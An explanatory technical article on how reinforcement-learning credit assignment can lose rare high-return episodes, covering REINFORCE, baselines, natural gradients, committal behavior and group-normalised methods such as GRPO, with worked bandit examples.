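# Rare high-return episodes in reinforcement learning: how credit assignment loses them and how methods try to keep them

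## How a learner decides which episodes matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make high rewards more likely. Occasionally the program does far better than usual by chance, such as when it finds a winning line of play or writes one correct proof among a thousand wrong ones. Whether it ever does so again depends on how the training procedure treats that attempt. Standard procedures may ignore it, reduce its influence, or discard it after one use.

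The learner's *policy* gives the probability of choosing each available action in a given situation, and training adjusts these probabilities. An *episode*, or *trajectory*, is one complete attempt at a task. Its *return* is the total reward, sometimes with later rewards discounted. When the learner is a language model, an episode is usually one full answer to a prompt, and researchers call each sampled answer a *rollout*.

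A reward is *sparse* when it is zero in almost every episode, as when a proof checker gives 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. It is *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, so that a handful of episodes can hold much of the total reward. In both cases, a few episodes carry the most information about how to do well, and they are the easiest to lose.

*Credit assignment* means deciding how much more or less likely each action should become, given the return that followed. Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961. It is difficult partly because the learner gets a single return for a whole series of decisions. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a girl who plays football badly but whose strong teammate wins the match. A simple learner in her place would make all her actions more likely,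 including her mistakes.

### The REINFORCE update

Many current algorithms descend from REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The name is an acronym, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) spells out: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". In modern notation the same three factors give the change in the policy's parameters after one action:

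Δθ = α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and Δθ is the change in them. The nonnegative factor α is the step size. G is the return that followed the action, and b is the *baseline*, a reference value that the learner subtracts from G. The difference G − b is the *advantage*, which is positive when the return was higher than the baseline. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters in this direction and makes the action more likely, while a negative advantage moves them in the opposite direction.

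The learner can apply the formula without knowing how the environment works or what produced the reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the return enters only as a number that scales the step, so the reward can come from a simulator, a physical robot or a yes-or-no check. The drawback is that the updates are noisy. In its simplest form, the method weights every action in an episode by the same return, so one lucky episode can change many probabilities at once.

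The baseline is meant to reduce that noise. It often comes from a *critic*, a second learned function that estimates the expected return from each situation. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action taken, because action probabilities sum to one, so a constant added to every return cancels out. The baseline can still affect which action a learner settles on, since learners follow individual updates and not their average. The average update over all the episodes the policy might produce points along the *policy gradient*, the direction of parameter change that raises expected return fastest.

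### Three actions, worked through

In a three-armed bandit, a learner chooses one of three actions in each episode. In this example, it chooses a common action with probability 0.699, a slightly better action with probability 0.3, and a far better action with probability 0.001. These actions return 1, 1.1 and 10, respectively. The baseline is the expected return, 0.699 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.039.

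Suppose the policy is a *softmax*, which keeps one score per action and sets each action's probability to the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. When this learner samples an action, the direction ∇ log π raises that action's score by one minus its probability and lowers each other action's score by that other action's probability. When these changes are weighted by the sampled action's advantage and averaged over how often each action occurs, the expected push on an action's score is its probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) states this rule for bandits in general.

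| Action | Probability | Return | Advantage | Expected push on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.699 | 1 | −0.039 | −0.027 |
| Slightly better | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.061 | 0.018 |
| Far better | 0.001 | 10 | 8.961 | 0.009 |

The far better action has an advantage almost 150 times that of the slightly better action, but it gets only half as much push. It would have to return about 17 for the two to get equal pushes.

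This behavior is correct for the objective, because a small step from this starting point gains more expected return by favoring the slightly better action. Raising that action's score by 0.1 increases the expected return by 0.0019. Raising the far better action's score by the same amount increases its probability only from 0.001 to 0.0011, which adds 0.0009 to the expected return.

With exact gradients, the policy would eventually settle on the far better action. Once the slightly better action has reached a probability of, for example, 0.899, with the far better one still at 0.001, the expected return is close to 1.1 and the advantage of the slightly better action has shrunk to about 0.001. The push toward it is then 0.001, compared with 0.009 toward the far better action. Mei and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients always converges to the best action from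 any starting policy, so the concern is how long convergence takes. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they bound the shortfall in expected return after t updates by 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has during learning. If c is 0.001, the bound is at least 1, the largest possible shortfall, for the first million updates.

The length of the delay depends on small differences in the initial policy. Mei and colleagues ran a bandit with returns of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 from two initial policies that both gave the worst action probability 0.94. Learning was quick when the best action had probability 0.05 and the second-best 0.01, but slow when these were swapped. In the slow case, the initial gradient is 0.038 for the second-best action and 0.009 for the best, so the second-best action comes to dominate the policy. The best action's advantage is then only about 0.1,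 which makes the switch to it slow. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, repeated the run from the bad start and found that plain policy gradient took more than 7000 iterations to escape. These runs had no sampling noise.

The same weighting also applies between tasks. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) considers an image classifier that learns only from whether its guess was right. An image it already labels correctly 99% of the time contributes more to the update than one it gets right half the time, even with infinite data. To correct this, the method multiplies each sampled term by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the advantage times the *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the action's probability. For the three actions above, with the default setting, the factor is nearly 1 for the far better action and about a half for the other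 two. The expected push becomes 0.0090 for the far better action and 0.0080 for the slightly better one, which reverses their order. The method does this by deliberately changing the direction of learning, and a more accurate estimate alone would not have had the same effect.

### What an average leaves out

Expected return is a sensible target for a system that gets one attempt. Many systems now get several attempts, and researchers use other measures for them. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. *Best-of-k* is the expected highest reward among k rollouts. Both reduce to the ordinary average when k = 1.

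A policy that always chose the slightly better action would have an expected return of 1.1, compared with 1.039 for the original policy. The original policy still tries the far better action once in a thousand episodes, so its expected best return over 1000 episodes is about 6.7. Training that moves from the original policy to the narrower one would therefore raise the average return slightly but reduce the expected best return over 1000 episodes from about 6.7 to 1.1.

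*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in terms of thresholds. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Each threshold counts equally, however rarely the policy exceeds it, so the objective gives no extra weight to a level that the policy has reached only once. More samples do not change this weighting. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, REINFORCE gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of pass@1, and extra rollouts only make that estimate less noisy.

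### Sixty-four episodes

The pushes so far have been exact averages, but a real learner estimates them from a batch of sampled episodes. A batch of 64 has about a 94% chance (0.999⁶⁴) of containing no instance of the far better action. The learner needs 693 episodes, almost eleven batches, for an even chance of seeing the action at least once.

In the 94% of batches that miss the action that returns 10, the learner sees only returns of 1 and 1.1, so it gets no evidence that 10 is possible. It shifts probability from the common action to the slightly better one. Once the slightly better action becomes the more frequent of the two, each such batch also tends to lower the probability of the far better action slightly, because the probabilities must sum to one. Ramasubramanian and colleagues describe how rollouts that become unlikely enough are rarely sampled again, and further improvement gets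 harder. In the extreme, the policy becomes nearly deterministic and stops trying alternatives, a condition known as *entropy collapse*.

When the far better action appears once in a batch, the push on its score is about 0.14, some fifteen times the expected value of 0.009. In most batches the push is almost zero, so the average over many batches matches the expected value. The estimator is unbiased, but most individual batches provide almost no information about the best action.

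The same problem arises in small groups of rollouts at much higher success rates. *I-SDPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, calculates the chance that all 16 answers to a prompt are wrong. This chance is 18.5% if each answer has a 10% chance of being right, 2.8% at 20%, and 0.33% at 30%. A method that scores each answer only against the others in its group learns nothing when they all fail. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained maze-solving policies that initially produced shortest-path solutions in as few as 0.01% of their rollouts. At that rate, a group of 16 contains no such solution 99.8% of the time. The standard methods they tested, which maximise average reward, did not learn reliably from such starts, even though failed routes earned partial credit for ending nearer the goal.

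This scarcity also occurs outside language models. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) studies a simulated agent looking for a partner to cooperate with, when most candidates would refuse any offer. When willing partners were rarer, the agent collected less gradient information, and policy-gradient methods had more difficulty finding a good policy.

### Four ways to lose a rare success

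A learner can fail to learn from a rare success because it never samples one. In this case, the 94% case, reweighting the data does not help because the data do not contain the event. Running more episodes helps, as does exploring in a way that makes the event more likely.

A learner can also sample the success but weight it only by its frequency, as the softmax rule does on average. The far better action is then reinforced half as strongly as a marginal improvement because it happens 300 times less often. Both this and the batches that miss the success result from maximising average return over a limited number of episodes, not from errors in the estimator. A researcher who wants a different outcome has to change the objective, the sampling or the weighting.

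Practical algorithms rarely weight actions by the raw advantage, and their adjustments can distort the weights. Many apply *advantage normalisation*, which rescales the advantages in a batch or group, usually to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Others cap extreme values or limit the *probability ratio*, which is an action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Engineers add these steps for stability. They may leave ordinary episodes almost unchanged, but they act on outliers such as a rare success. Capping every advantage at 1, for example, would not affect the slightly better action but would reduce the expected push on the far better one from 0.009 to about 0.001.

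Finally, the learner may use the success once and discard it. Standard REINFORCE is *on-policy*, meaning it updates on episodes from the current policy, then discards them and samples new ones. Suppose a batch of 64 does contain the far better action once, along with a typical mix of the others, and the step size is 1. The update raises that action's probability from 0.001 to about 0.0013. The next batch still has a 92% chance of missing that action, which would leave the learner with no example of it.

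Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analysed the effect of taking many gradient steps on data from one fixed version of the policy before sampling again. Each stage pulls the policy towards a target that multiplies every action's old probability by its return and rescales the results to sum to one. If each stage reached its target exactly, four stages would raise the probability of the far better action from 0.001 to 0.0096, 0.086, 0.48 and then 0.90. For a bandit with K actions whose best action starts at a small probability x, they proved that the on-policy version can stay near worse actions for a number of steps that grows like (1/x)^(K − 1). With suitable reuse of data, the number grows only like (1/x) × log(1/x). For three actions and x = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 7000 steps instead of a million. The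 proof assumes exact expectations, so it applies to slow weighting and early discarding but not to a success that never appears in the sample.

So far we have assumed that the learner should learn from the return of 10. Suppose the rare action returns 10 once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise. Its true average is then 0.1, the worst of the three, and a learner that favored it because of one lucky result would be making a mistake. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split a return into the policy's average, the effect of the learner's own actions and the effect of chance in the environment. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how credit computed from few rollouts can over-reward a bad action that happened to succeed. The program or person assigning the reward may also have made a mistake. A single high return can therefore come from a better way to act, luck or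 a grading mistake, and the learner cannot tell which from the return alone.

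## A three-armed bandit where the lowest-variance baseline can pick the wrong arm

Two lines of algebra prove that a baseline b leaves the average REINFORCE update unchanged if it does not depend on the sampled action:

average of b × ∇ log π(a) = b × Σ π(a) × ∇ log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a)

= b × ∇ Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

The first line holds because ∇ log π(a) equals ∇π(a) / π(a), and the second because the probabilities always sum to one.

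The baseline changes how noisy the individual updates are. Suppose two equally likely actions return 101 and 100, and the step size is 1. Without a baseline, a sample of the better action raises its score by 50.5, while a sample of the worse action lowers the better one's score by 50. The average is a gain of 0.25, but the individual updates are about 200 times as large. With a baseline of 100.5, either sample raises the better action's score by 0.25.

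Practitioners use baselines to reduce variance, and researchers have looked for ones that reduce it further. For the ordinary gradient, the lowest-variance baseline is a weighted average of the rewards, E[r × ‖∇ log π‖²] / E[‖∇ log π‖²], where ‖∇ log π‖ is the length of the gradient vector for the sampled action. A more common choice is the *value function*, which is the policy's expected return. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that variance can be a bad guide to choosing between baselines, using a bandit small enough to work through by hand.

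### Fifteen runs from a bad start

The bandit has three arms with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy is a softmax with initial scores of 0, 3 and 5, so it initially chooses the best arm 0.6% of the time, the middle arm 11.8% and the worst arm 87.6%. The highest reward is therefore rare at first only because the policy seldom chooses the best arm.

Chung and colleagues ran 15 learners with each of four baselines, at a step size of 0.025. Two of the baselines were the same distance from the minimum-variance baseline, one above it and one below. Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so these two had the same variance, and variance could not explain any difference between them.

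| Baseline | Variance | Outcome of the 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-variance baseline minus ½ | Higher | Some settled on the middle arm |
| Lowest-variance baseline | Lowest | Some settled on the middle arm |
| Lowest-variance baseline plus ½ | Same as for minus ½ | All headed to the best arm |
| Value function | Higher than the lowest | All headed to the best arm, some slowly |

In a repeat with 40 runs per baseline, many runs again failed with the lowered baseline and a few with the lowest-variance one. The value function was reliable but so slow that the experimenters trained it for twice as many steps. The bad start matters a great deal, though, since the lowest-variance baseline did very well when all three arms began with equal probability.

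### Dividing by the probability

These learners used the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy. (Formally, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the action probabilities shift when the parameters do.) For a softmax policy this amounts to dividing by the probability of the sampled action:

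change in the sampled action's score = α × (r − b) / π(a)

This removes the weighting by probability that made the ordinary gradient favor common actions. The learner still samples a rare action infrequently, but each sample changes that action's score by a large amount. The two effects cancel, so the expected update to an action's score is its advantage. In the earlier bandit with returns of 1, 1.1 and 10, the expected update is 8.961 for the action that returns 10 and 0.061 for the action that returns 1.1.

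The value baseline starts at 0.089. One sample of the best arm raises its score by 0.025 × 0.911 / 0.0059, or about 3.9, which takes its probability from 0.59% to 22%. With the same baseline and step size, the ordinary gradient would raise the score by about 0.02 and the probability from 0.59% to 0.61%.

With exact gradients, the natural gradient corrects the slow weighting of rare successes. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that its shortfall in this setting shrinks exponentially, whereas the ordinary gradient's shrinks only like 1/t. They describe it as the prototype for TRPO and PPO, two widely used training algorithms. But a learner that estimates the gradient from samples divides by a number that may be close to zero, so the variance of its updates is unbounded.

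### Where the lowest-variance baseline goes wrong

Most of that variance comes from the rarest arm, because its update has the smallest divisor. Putting the baseline close to the rarest arm's reward reduces the variance by making that arm's advantage almost zero. In the usual form of the natural gradient, the lowest-variance baseline is the average of the three rewards, each weighted by 1/π(a).

At the start, the rarest arm is the best one, and the formula gives a baseline of 0.98. A sample of the best arm then has an advantage of 0.02, compared with 0.91 under the value baseline, and raises that arm's score by 0.09 instead of 3.9. The variance is about 140 times lower, but only because the learner gives the rare success almost no credit.

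The average update is still correct, because the learner also lowers the scores of the other two arms when it samples them. The more serious problem arises once the worst arm has become rare. The table shows the policy that the exact natural gradient would produce, where each arm's score grows by 0.025 times its reward at every step.

| Step | Best arm | Middle arm | Worst arm | Lowest-variance baseline | Value baseline |
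|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 11.8% | 87.6% | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 166 | 11% | 63% | 26% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 31% | 66% | 3% | 0.10 | 0.78 |

By step 300 the worst arm is the rarest, which has pulled the lowest-variance baseline down almost to zero. A sample of the middle arm now has an advantage of 0.6, so the learner makes that arm more likely each time it samples it, which is two times in three. With the value baseline, the same sample has an advantage of −0.08, and the learner makes the arm less likely. Real runs vary around this path, and one that by chance draws the middle arm often enough at this stage may never recover.

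### Committal behavior

When the baseline is low, nearly every sampled action has a positive advantage, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. Chung and colleagues call this *committal behavior*. With a high baseline, most updates make the sampled action less likely, which keeps the policy varied but can slow convergence.

The mechanism is easiest to see with two arms that return 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. The advantages are 2 and 1, so drawing either arm makes that arm more likely. Suppose the arms start out equally likely, the step size is 0.5, and the learner draws the worse arm. Its probability rises from 50% to 73%, and further draws of the same arm raise it to 84%, 91%, and 94%. The chance of drawing the worse arm forever is the product of all these probabilities, which approach 1 so quickly that the product levels off at about 0.24 instead of shrinking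 to zero. Roughly a quarter of such learners would never try the better arm, even though the average update favors it at every step.

In an experiment with this baseline, Chung and colleagues ran 100 learners for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. At the smallest step size, 5% of the learners ended on the worse arm, compared with 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Larger steps made the learners settle on an arm sooner, whether or not it was the best one.

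Reducing the variance would fix the two-armed case, because the lowest-variance baseline there equals the current probability of the worse arm and makes every update identical and correct. The counterexample therefore needs a third arm. With rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, a natural-gradient learner using the lowest-variance baseline provably has a positive probability of converging to a worse arm, while another baseline with higher variance leads to the best arm with probability 1.

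The proof of failure starts with all three arms equally likely, where the lowest-variance baseline is about 0.57. The middle arm's reward of 0.7 is above this, so drawing that arm raises its score. As the learner keeps drawing it, the baseline falls towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, and the middle arm's advantage stays positive. Each draw therefore raises the score by at least a fixed amount, so the probability of drawing another arm shrinks exponentially and the two-armed argument applies.

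Any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 succeeds, and the paper calls this a *gap baseline*. The sign of each advantage matters here. It is positive for the best arm and negative for the others, so every draw of the best arm raises its score, every draw of another arm lowers that arm's score, and the best arm's probability can never fall.

The theorem proves that failure is possible but does not show that it is likely. The 40 test runs that used the lowest-variance baseline and started from equal probabilities showed little sign of it. The gap baseline is also impractical, because the learner would have to know roughly the rewards of the two best arms, and a learner that has hardly ever drawn the best arm does not know this.

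### How fast is too fast

Mei, Dai and colleagues measure committal behavior by its *committal rate*. This is how quickly the total probability of the other arms, 1 − π(a), goes to zero when the learner is forced to draw the same arm a forever. The rate is 2 if this probability shrinks like 1/t² and infinite if it shrinks exponentially. Formally, it is the largest power κ for which t^κ × (1 − π(a)) stays bounded (or the limit of such powers).

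They proved that a learner can be certain of reaching the best arm only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse arm. The threshold is 1 because if the chance of trying something else falls like 1/t, the chances add up to infinity and the learner will eventually try something else. If the chance falls like 1/t², the sum is finite and the learner might never do so. For positive rewards and no baseline, the ordinary gradient has a rate of exactly 1 and the natural gradient has an infinite rate.

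A low rate of settling on a wrong arm is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the best arm. If the baseline is higher than the best reward, a natural-gradient learner lowers the probability of every arm it draws. Its policy never settles on any arm, so its rate of settling on a wrong one is zero.

The same theory implies that, without outside information about which arm is best, a method that can converge faster than 1/t must also have some chance of converging to the wrong arm. The practical answer may be to accept that risk and train several times. If each run independently has a 22% chance of failing, three runs will all fail about 1% of the time. Mei, Dai and colleagues see this risk as one reason practitioners who use fast methods need to try several random seeds. Their proofs assume rewards without noise.

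### Three ways to avoid the trap

In a later paper with Mei, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), Chung and Thomas explain why the value function did so well. When the policy is nearly certain to draw one arm, its expected return is nearly equal to that arm's reward. The arm's advantage is then close to zero, so further draws barely raise its score. This lowers the committal rate of the natural gradient from infinity to 1, and the learner keeps trying other arms. Once it draws a better one, the expected return rises above the dominant arm's reward, and each draw of the dominant arm then makes that arm less likely. The variance is unbounded with or without this baseline, so lower variance cannot explain why the method works.

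Even with the guarantee, learning can be very slow. In a simulation with 20 arms, the best arm had an average reward of 0.97 and the second-best 0.95, with noise of about ±3. Starting from a policy that chose the second-best arm 88% of the time, the learner needed about 8 million steps to escape. The proof for noisy rewards also uses a step size proportional to the sampled action's probability. This restores the guarantee but gives up much of the speed, because it cancels the division by that probability that let a single success move the policy so far.

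Another option is to use the ordinary gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that it converges to the best arm with a small enough constant step size, without any technique for reducing variance. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to every constant step size, provided no two arms have the same average reward. In a test with four arms, all ten runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one run in ten was still stuck at a step size of 100, and three in ten at 1000. The theorem guarantees that these runs will eventually converge to the best arm, but it gives no useful limit on how long that takes.

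Later work has measured the effect of that wait by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) finds a sharp threshold for the step size in the two-arm case, proportional to the gap between the arms' average rewards. Regret grows only logarithmically with time below this threshold, but can grow like a power of time above it.

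The problem can be much worse with more arms. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies two good arms with almost the same average reward among many bad ones. While the learner is abandoning the bad arms, noise pushes it towards one of the good arms more or less at random, and it can then be stuck with the slightly worse one for a very long time. Avoiding this requires a step size on the order of the square of the gap between the two arms' average rewards, so a gap of 0.01 requires steps on the order of 0.0001. The analysis uses a continuous-time approximation and a number of arms that grows with the logarithm of the run length. Lattimore does not expect the same failure with only three arms. A companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), proves that steps of roughly this size are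 small enough in the ordinary discrete-time algorithm.

The remaining option is to separate the policy that chooses actions from the one being trained. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline if the learner samples every arm often enough and divides each update by the probability with which it sampled the arm (*importance sampling*). The minimum sampling probability may shrink over time, but more slowly than 1/√t. If the learner in the three-armed bandit made half its draws evenly across the arms, it would draw the best arm 17% of the time at the start instead of 0.6%. This helps both when a success never appears in the data and when it appears but is then forgotten. However, many draws go to arms the learner already has good reason to avoid.

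### From three arms to a large network

A bandit is a special case of a reinforcement-learning problem, so a guarantee that fails for bandits cannot hold for reinforcement learning in general. This does not show that the failure is common in practice. Chung and colleagues looked for it in a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, where goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 lay near the start and a goal worth 1 lay in the farthest room. With the natural gradient, the agent could not reach any goal when the baseline was 1 below the lowest-variance one, while agents with higher baselines got higher returns. With the ordinary gradient, the differences were small, and in one version the higher baselines kept the policy more varied but reduced its returns.

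The convergence guarantees are harder to carry over to large networks, because they mostly concern policies with a separate score for each action. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result for arbitrary constant step sizes to scores computed as weighted sums of an action's features, under certain conditions on the features and rewards. A large network still differs greatly from this setting, because its actions share parameters and an update after one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Sampling all answers equally often is impractical for a language model, since almost all strings of text are useless. The proof that a value baseline restores convergence assumes that the learner knows its policy's true expected return. In a large network, the learner has to estimate that return with a critic or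 from the other rollouts in the same group.

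## One correct answer among many wrong ones: group normalisation in language-model training

Training a critic for a language model means running a second large network alongside the first. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, call it the de facto standard for training language models to reason. For each prompt, the model samples a group of G answers, a program grades them, and each answer's advantage is its standing within the group:

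advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. In maths and programming, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Some methods leave out the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group's mean reward, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other G − 1 answers. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the formulas for more than twenty such schemes, and on that list RLOO is Dr. GRPO multiplied by G/(G − 1). MaxRL, proposed in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation.

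### One success in sixteen

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a prompt and one is correct. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or 0.242. Under GRPO, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.242 = 3.87, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26. The corresponding advantages are 0.94 and −0.06 under Dr. GRPO, and 15 and −1 under MaxRL.

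The table gives the advantage of each correct answer as the number of correct answers in the group changes.

| Correct answers out of 16 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A larger learning rate would scale up a whole column, so it is more useful to compare values within a column than across columns. A lone success gets 1.9 times as much credit as a success on a half-solved prompt under Dr. GRPO, 3.87 times as much under GRPO, and 15 times as much under MaxRL.

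People often say that normalisation washes out rare successes. With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies them, because a group that is almost unanimous has a small standard deviation. (The ceiling of 3.87 in a group of 16 holds for any reward, which becomes a problem when rewards can be arbitrarily large.)

A group with one correct answer still carries less weight under GRPO than a half-solved group, because it has only one success to reinforce. In a group of 16, the advantages of the correct answers total 3.87 when one answer is correct and 8 when eight are. Dr. GRPO gives totals of 0.94 and 4, so the hard prompt has about a quarter of the half-solved prompt's influence, down from about half under GRPO. Of the three methods, only MaxRL gives the hard prompt more influence, with totals of 15 and 8. GRPO is also symmetric around the half-solved case. Its total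 is again 3.87 when 15 answers are correct, so a prompt that the model has nearly mastered affects training as much as one it has barely begun to solve.

### All sixteen wrong

If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, whichever denominator the method uses. At a success rate of 1%, the model fails all 16 attempts in 85% of groups.

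Groups with no correct answer can make up most of the data. In *TRiMS*, Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in fewer words by cutting answers off at 4096 tokens or fewer, which made correct answers scarcer. Early in training, more than half of their groups contained no correct answer. Before computing advantages, they removed groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong, so every group left in the batch provided a learning signal. However, a prompt whose group has no correct answer still contributes nothing. To learn from it, the model needs more attempts, an easier version of the task, or a stored success from an earlier attempt to replay.

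### One denominator for the whole batch

Bian and colleagues also changed the denominator, dividing by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch while still subtracting each group's own mean. Every prompt then has the same divisor, so the relative weights are the same as in Dr. GRPO and a lone success no longer gets extra credit.

In their runs, the largest advantage was 3.75 when normalised by the group's standard deviation and 1.88 when normalised by the batch's. The 3.75 matches a single correct answer in a group of 16, if the standard deviation is computed with G − 1 instead of G. The same answer would get 1.88 if the batch's standard deviation were 0.5, the maximum for right-or-wrong rewards.

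Bian and colleagues made this reduction deliberately. They argue that large advantages change token probabilities so fast that GRPO's limit on the probability ratio soon cuts off the updates, which wastes the signal that the division had amplified. The two versions earned similar rewards until about step 280, when the reward for the version with group-level division dropped sharply. Its accuracy on AMC, a set of competition maths problems, fell below 5% in the middle of training, while the batch-wide version stayed above 10%. This result comes from one task with unusually scarce rewards, but amplifying lone successes ought to be most useful when rewards are scarce.

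### Are hard prompts underrated?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that group methods give too little credit on hard prompts for a different reason. They compare the estimated advantage (the reward minus the group's mean reward) with the true advantage (the reward minus p, the model's actual success rate on that prompt). They consider only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, because groups that are all right or all wrong produce no update.

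For a hard prompt, the mean of a mixed group overestimates the true success rate p on average, because the group must include at least one correct answer. With p = 1% and 16 answers, mixed groups average 6.7% correct. The estimated advantage of a correct answer is then 0.93 on average instead of 0.99, and that of a wrong answer is −0.07 instead of −0.01. Yang and colleagues proved that the advantage estimate is too low on average when p is below one half and too high when p is above it. If p is less than 1/G, where G is the number of answers in the group, the estimate is too low in every mixed group.

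The theorem is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on leaving out the unanimous groups. If they are counted, with their advantages of zero, the average update from subtracting the mean is exactly the policy gradient multiplied by (G − 1)/G, because each answer's own reward makes up 1/G of the mean it is compared with. This factor is the same for every prompt, so hard prompts lose nothing relative to easy ones, and RLOO removes it. The theorems also concern advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation, so they do not show that GRPO, which does divide and raises the advantage of a lone success from 0.94 to 3.87, gives that success too little credit.

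HA-DW, the correction that Yang and colleagues propose, may still be useful. It keeps a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy across batches and treats a prompt as hard if its group's accuracy is below that estimate. It enlarges the advantages of correct answers and shrinks those of wrong ones on hard prompts, and does the opposite on easy prompts. The factor is exponential in the gap between the group's accuracy and the running estimate. If the running estimate is 50% and one answer in 16 is correct, the gap is 0.44, so HA-DW multiplies the correct answer's advantage by 1.55 and the wrong ones' by 0.65, before scaling by a constant.

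With groups of eight answers per prompt, adding HA-DW to GRPO raised average accuracy over five maths benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base, two openly available models from Alibaba. For the smaller model, the gain on MATH-500 came from the benchmark's hardest levels, where accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points. GRPO with HA-DW also did better with eight answers per prompt than plain GRPO did with 16.

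When Yang and colleagues replaced the running estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, the smaller model still averaged between 47.8% and 48.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving more weight to correct answers to hard prompts, rather than from using the history. A method could apply this weighting without any theory of bias.

### Rare kinds of correct answer

Group normalisation can also lose a rare correct method on a prompt that the model often solves. Suppose 50% of the model's answers to a prompt are wrong, 49% use a familiar correct method and 1% use an unusual correct one. The grader gives both correct methods a reward of 1, so the rewards don't distinguish the rare method from the familiar one.

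Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update without containing the rare method. If μ is the probability of any correct answer and τ is the probability of the rare kind, the chance for a group of N answers is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that no answer is of the rare kind. The other two subtract the chance that every answer is correct in the common way and the chance that every answer is wrong, since neither kind of group produces an update. For the example above, the result is 49% with two answers, 92% with eight, 72% with 32 and 8% with 256. Groups of two almost always miss the rare method, but half the time their answers are all correct or all wrong, so the policy doesn't change. Groups of a few hundred usually include the rare method. Most researchers' compute budgets allow sizes in between,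 where most groups change the policy without including the rare method.

Each such update makes the familiar method more likely, partly by taking probability from the rare one. Suppose a series of updates raises the softmax score of the familiar method by 1 and lowers the scores of the wrong answers by 1. The success rate climbs from 50% to 88%, so a researcher who tracked only accuracy would miss that the rare method's probability had fallen from 1% to 0.66%.

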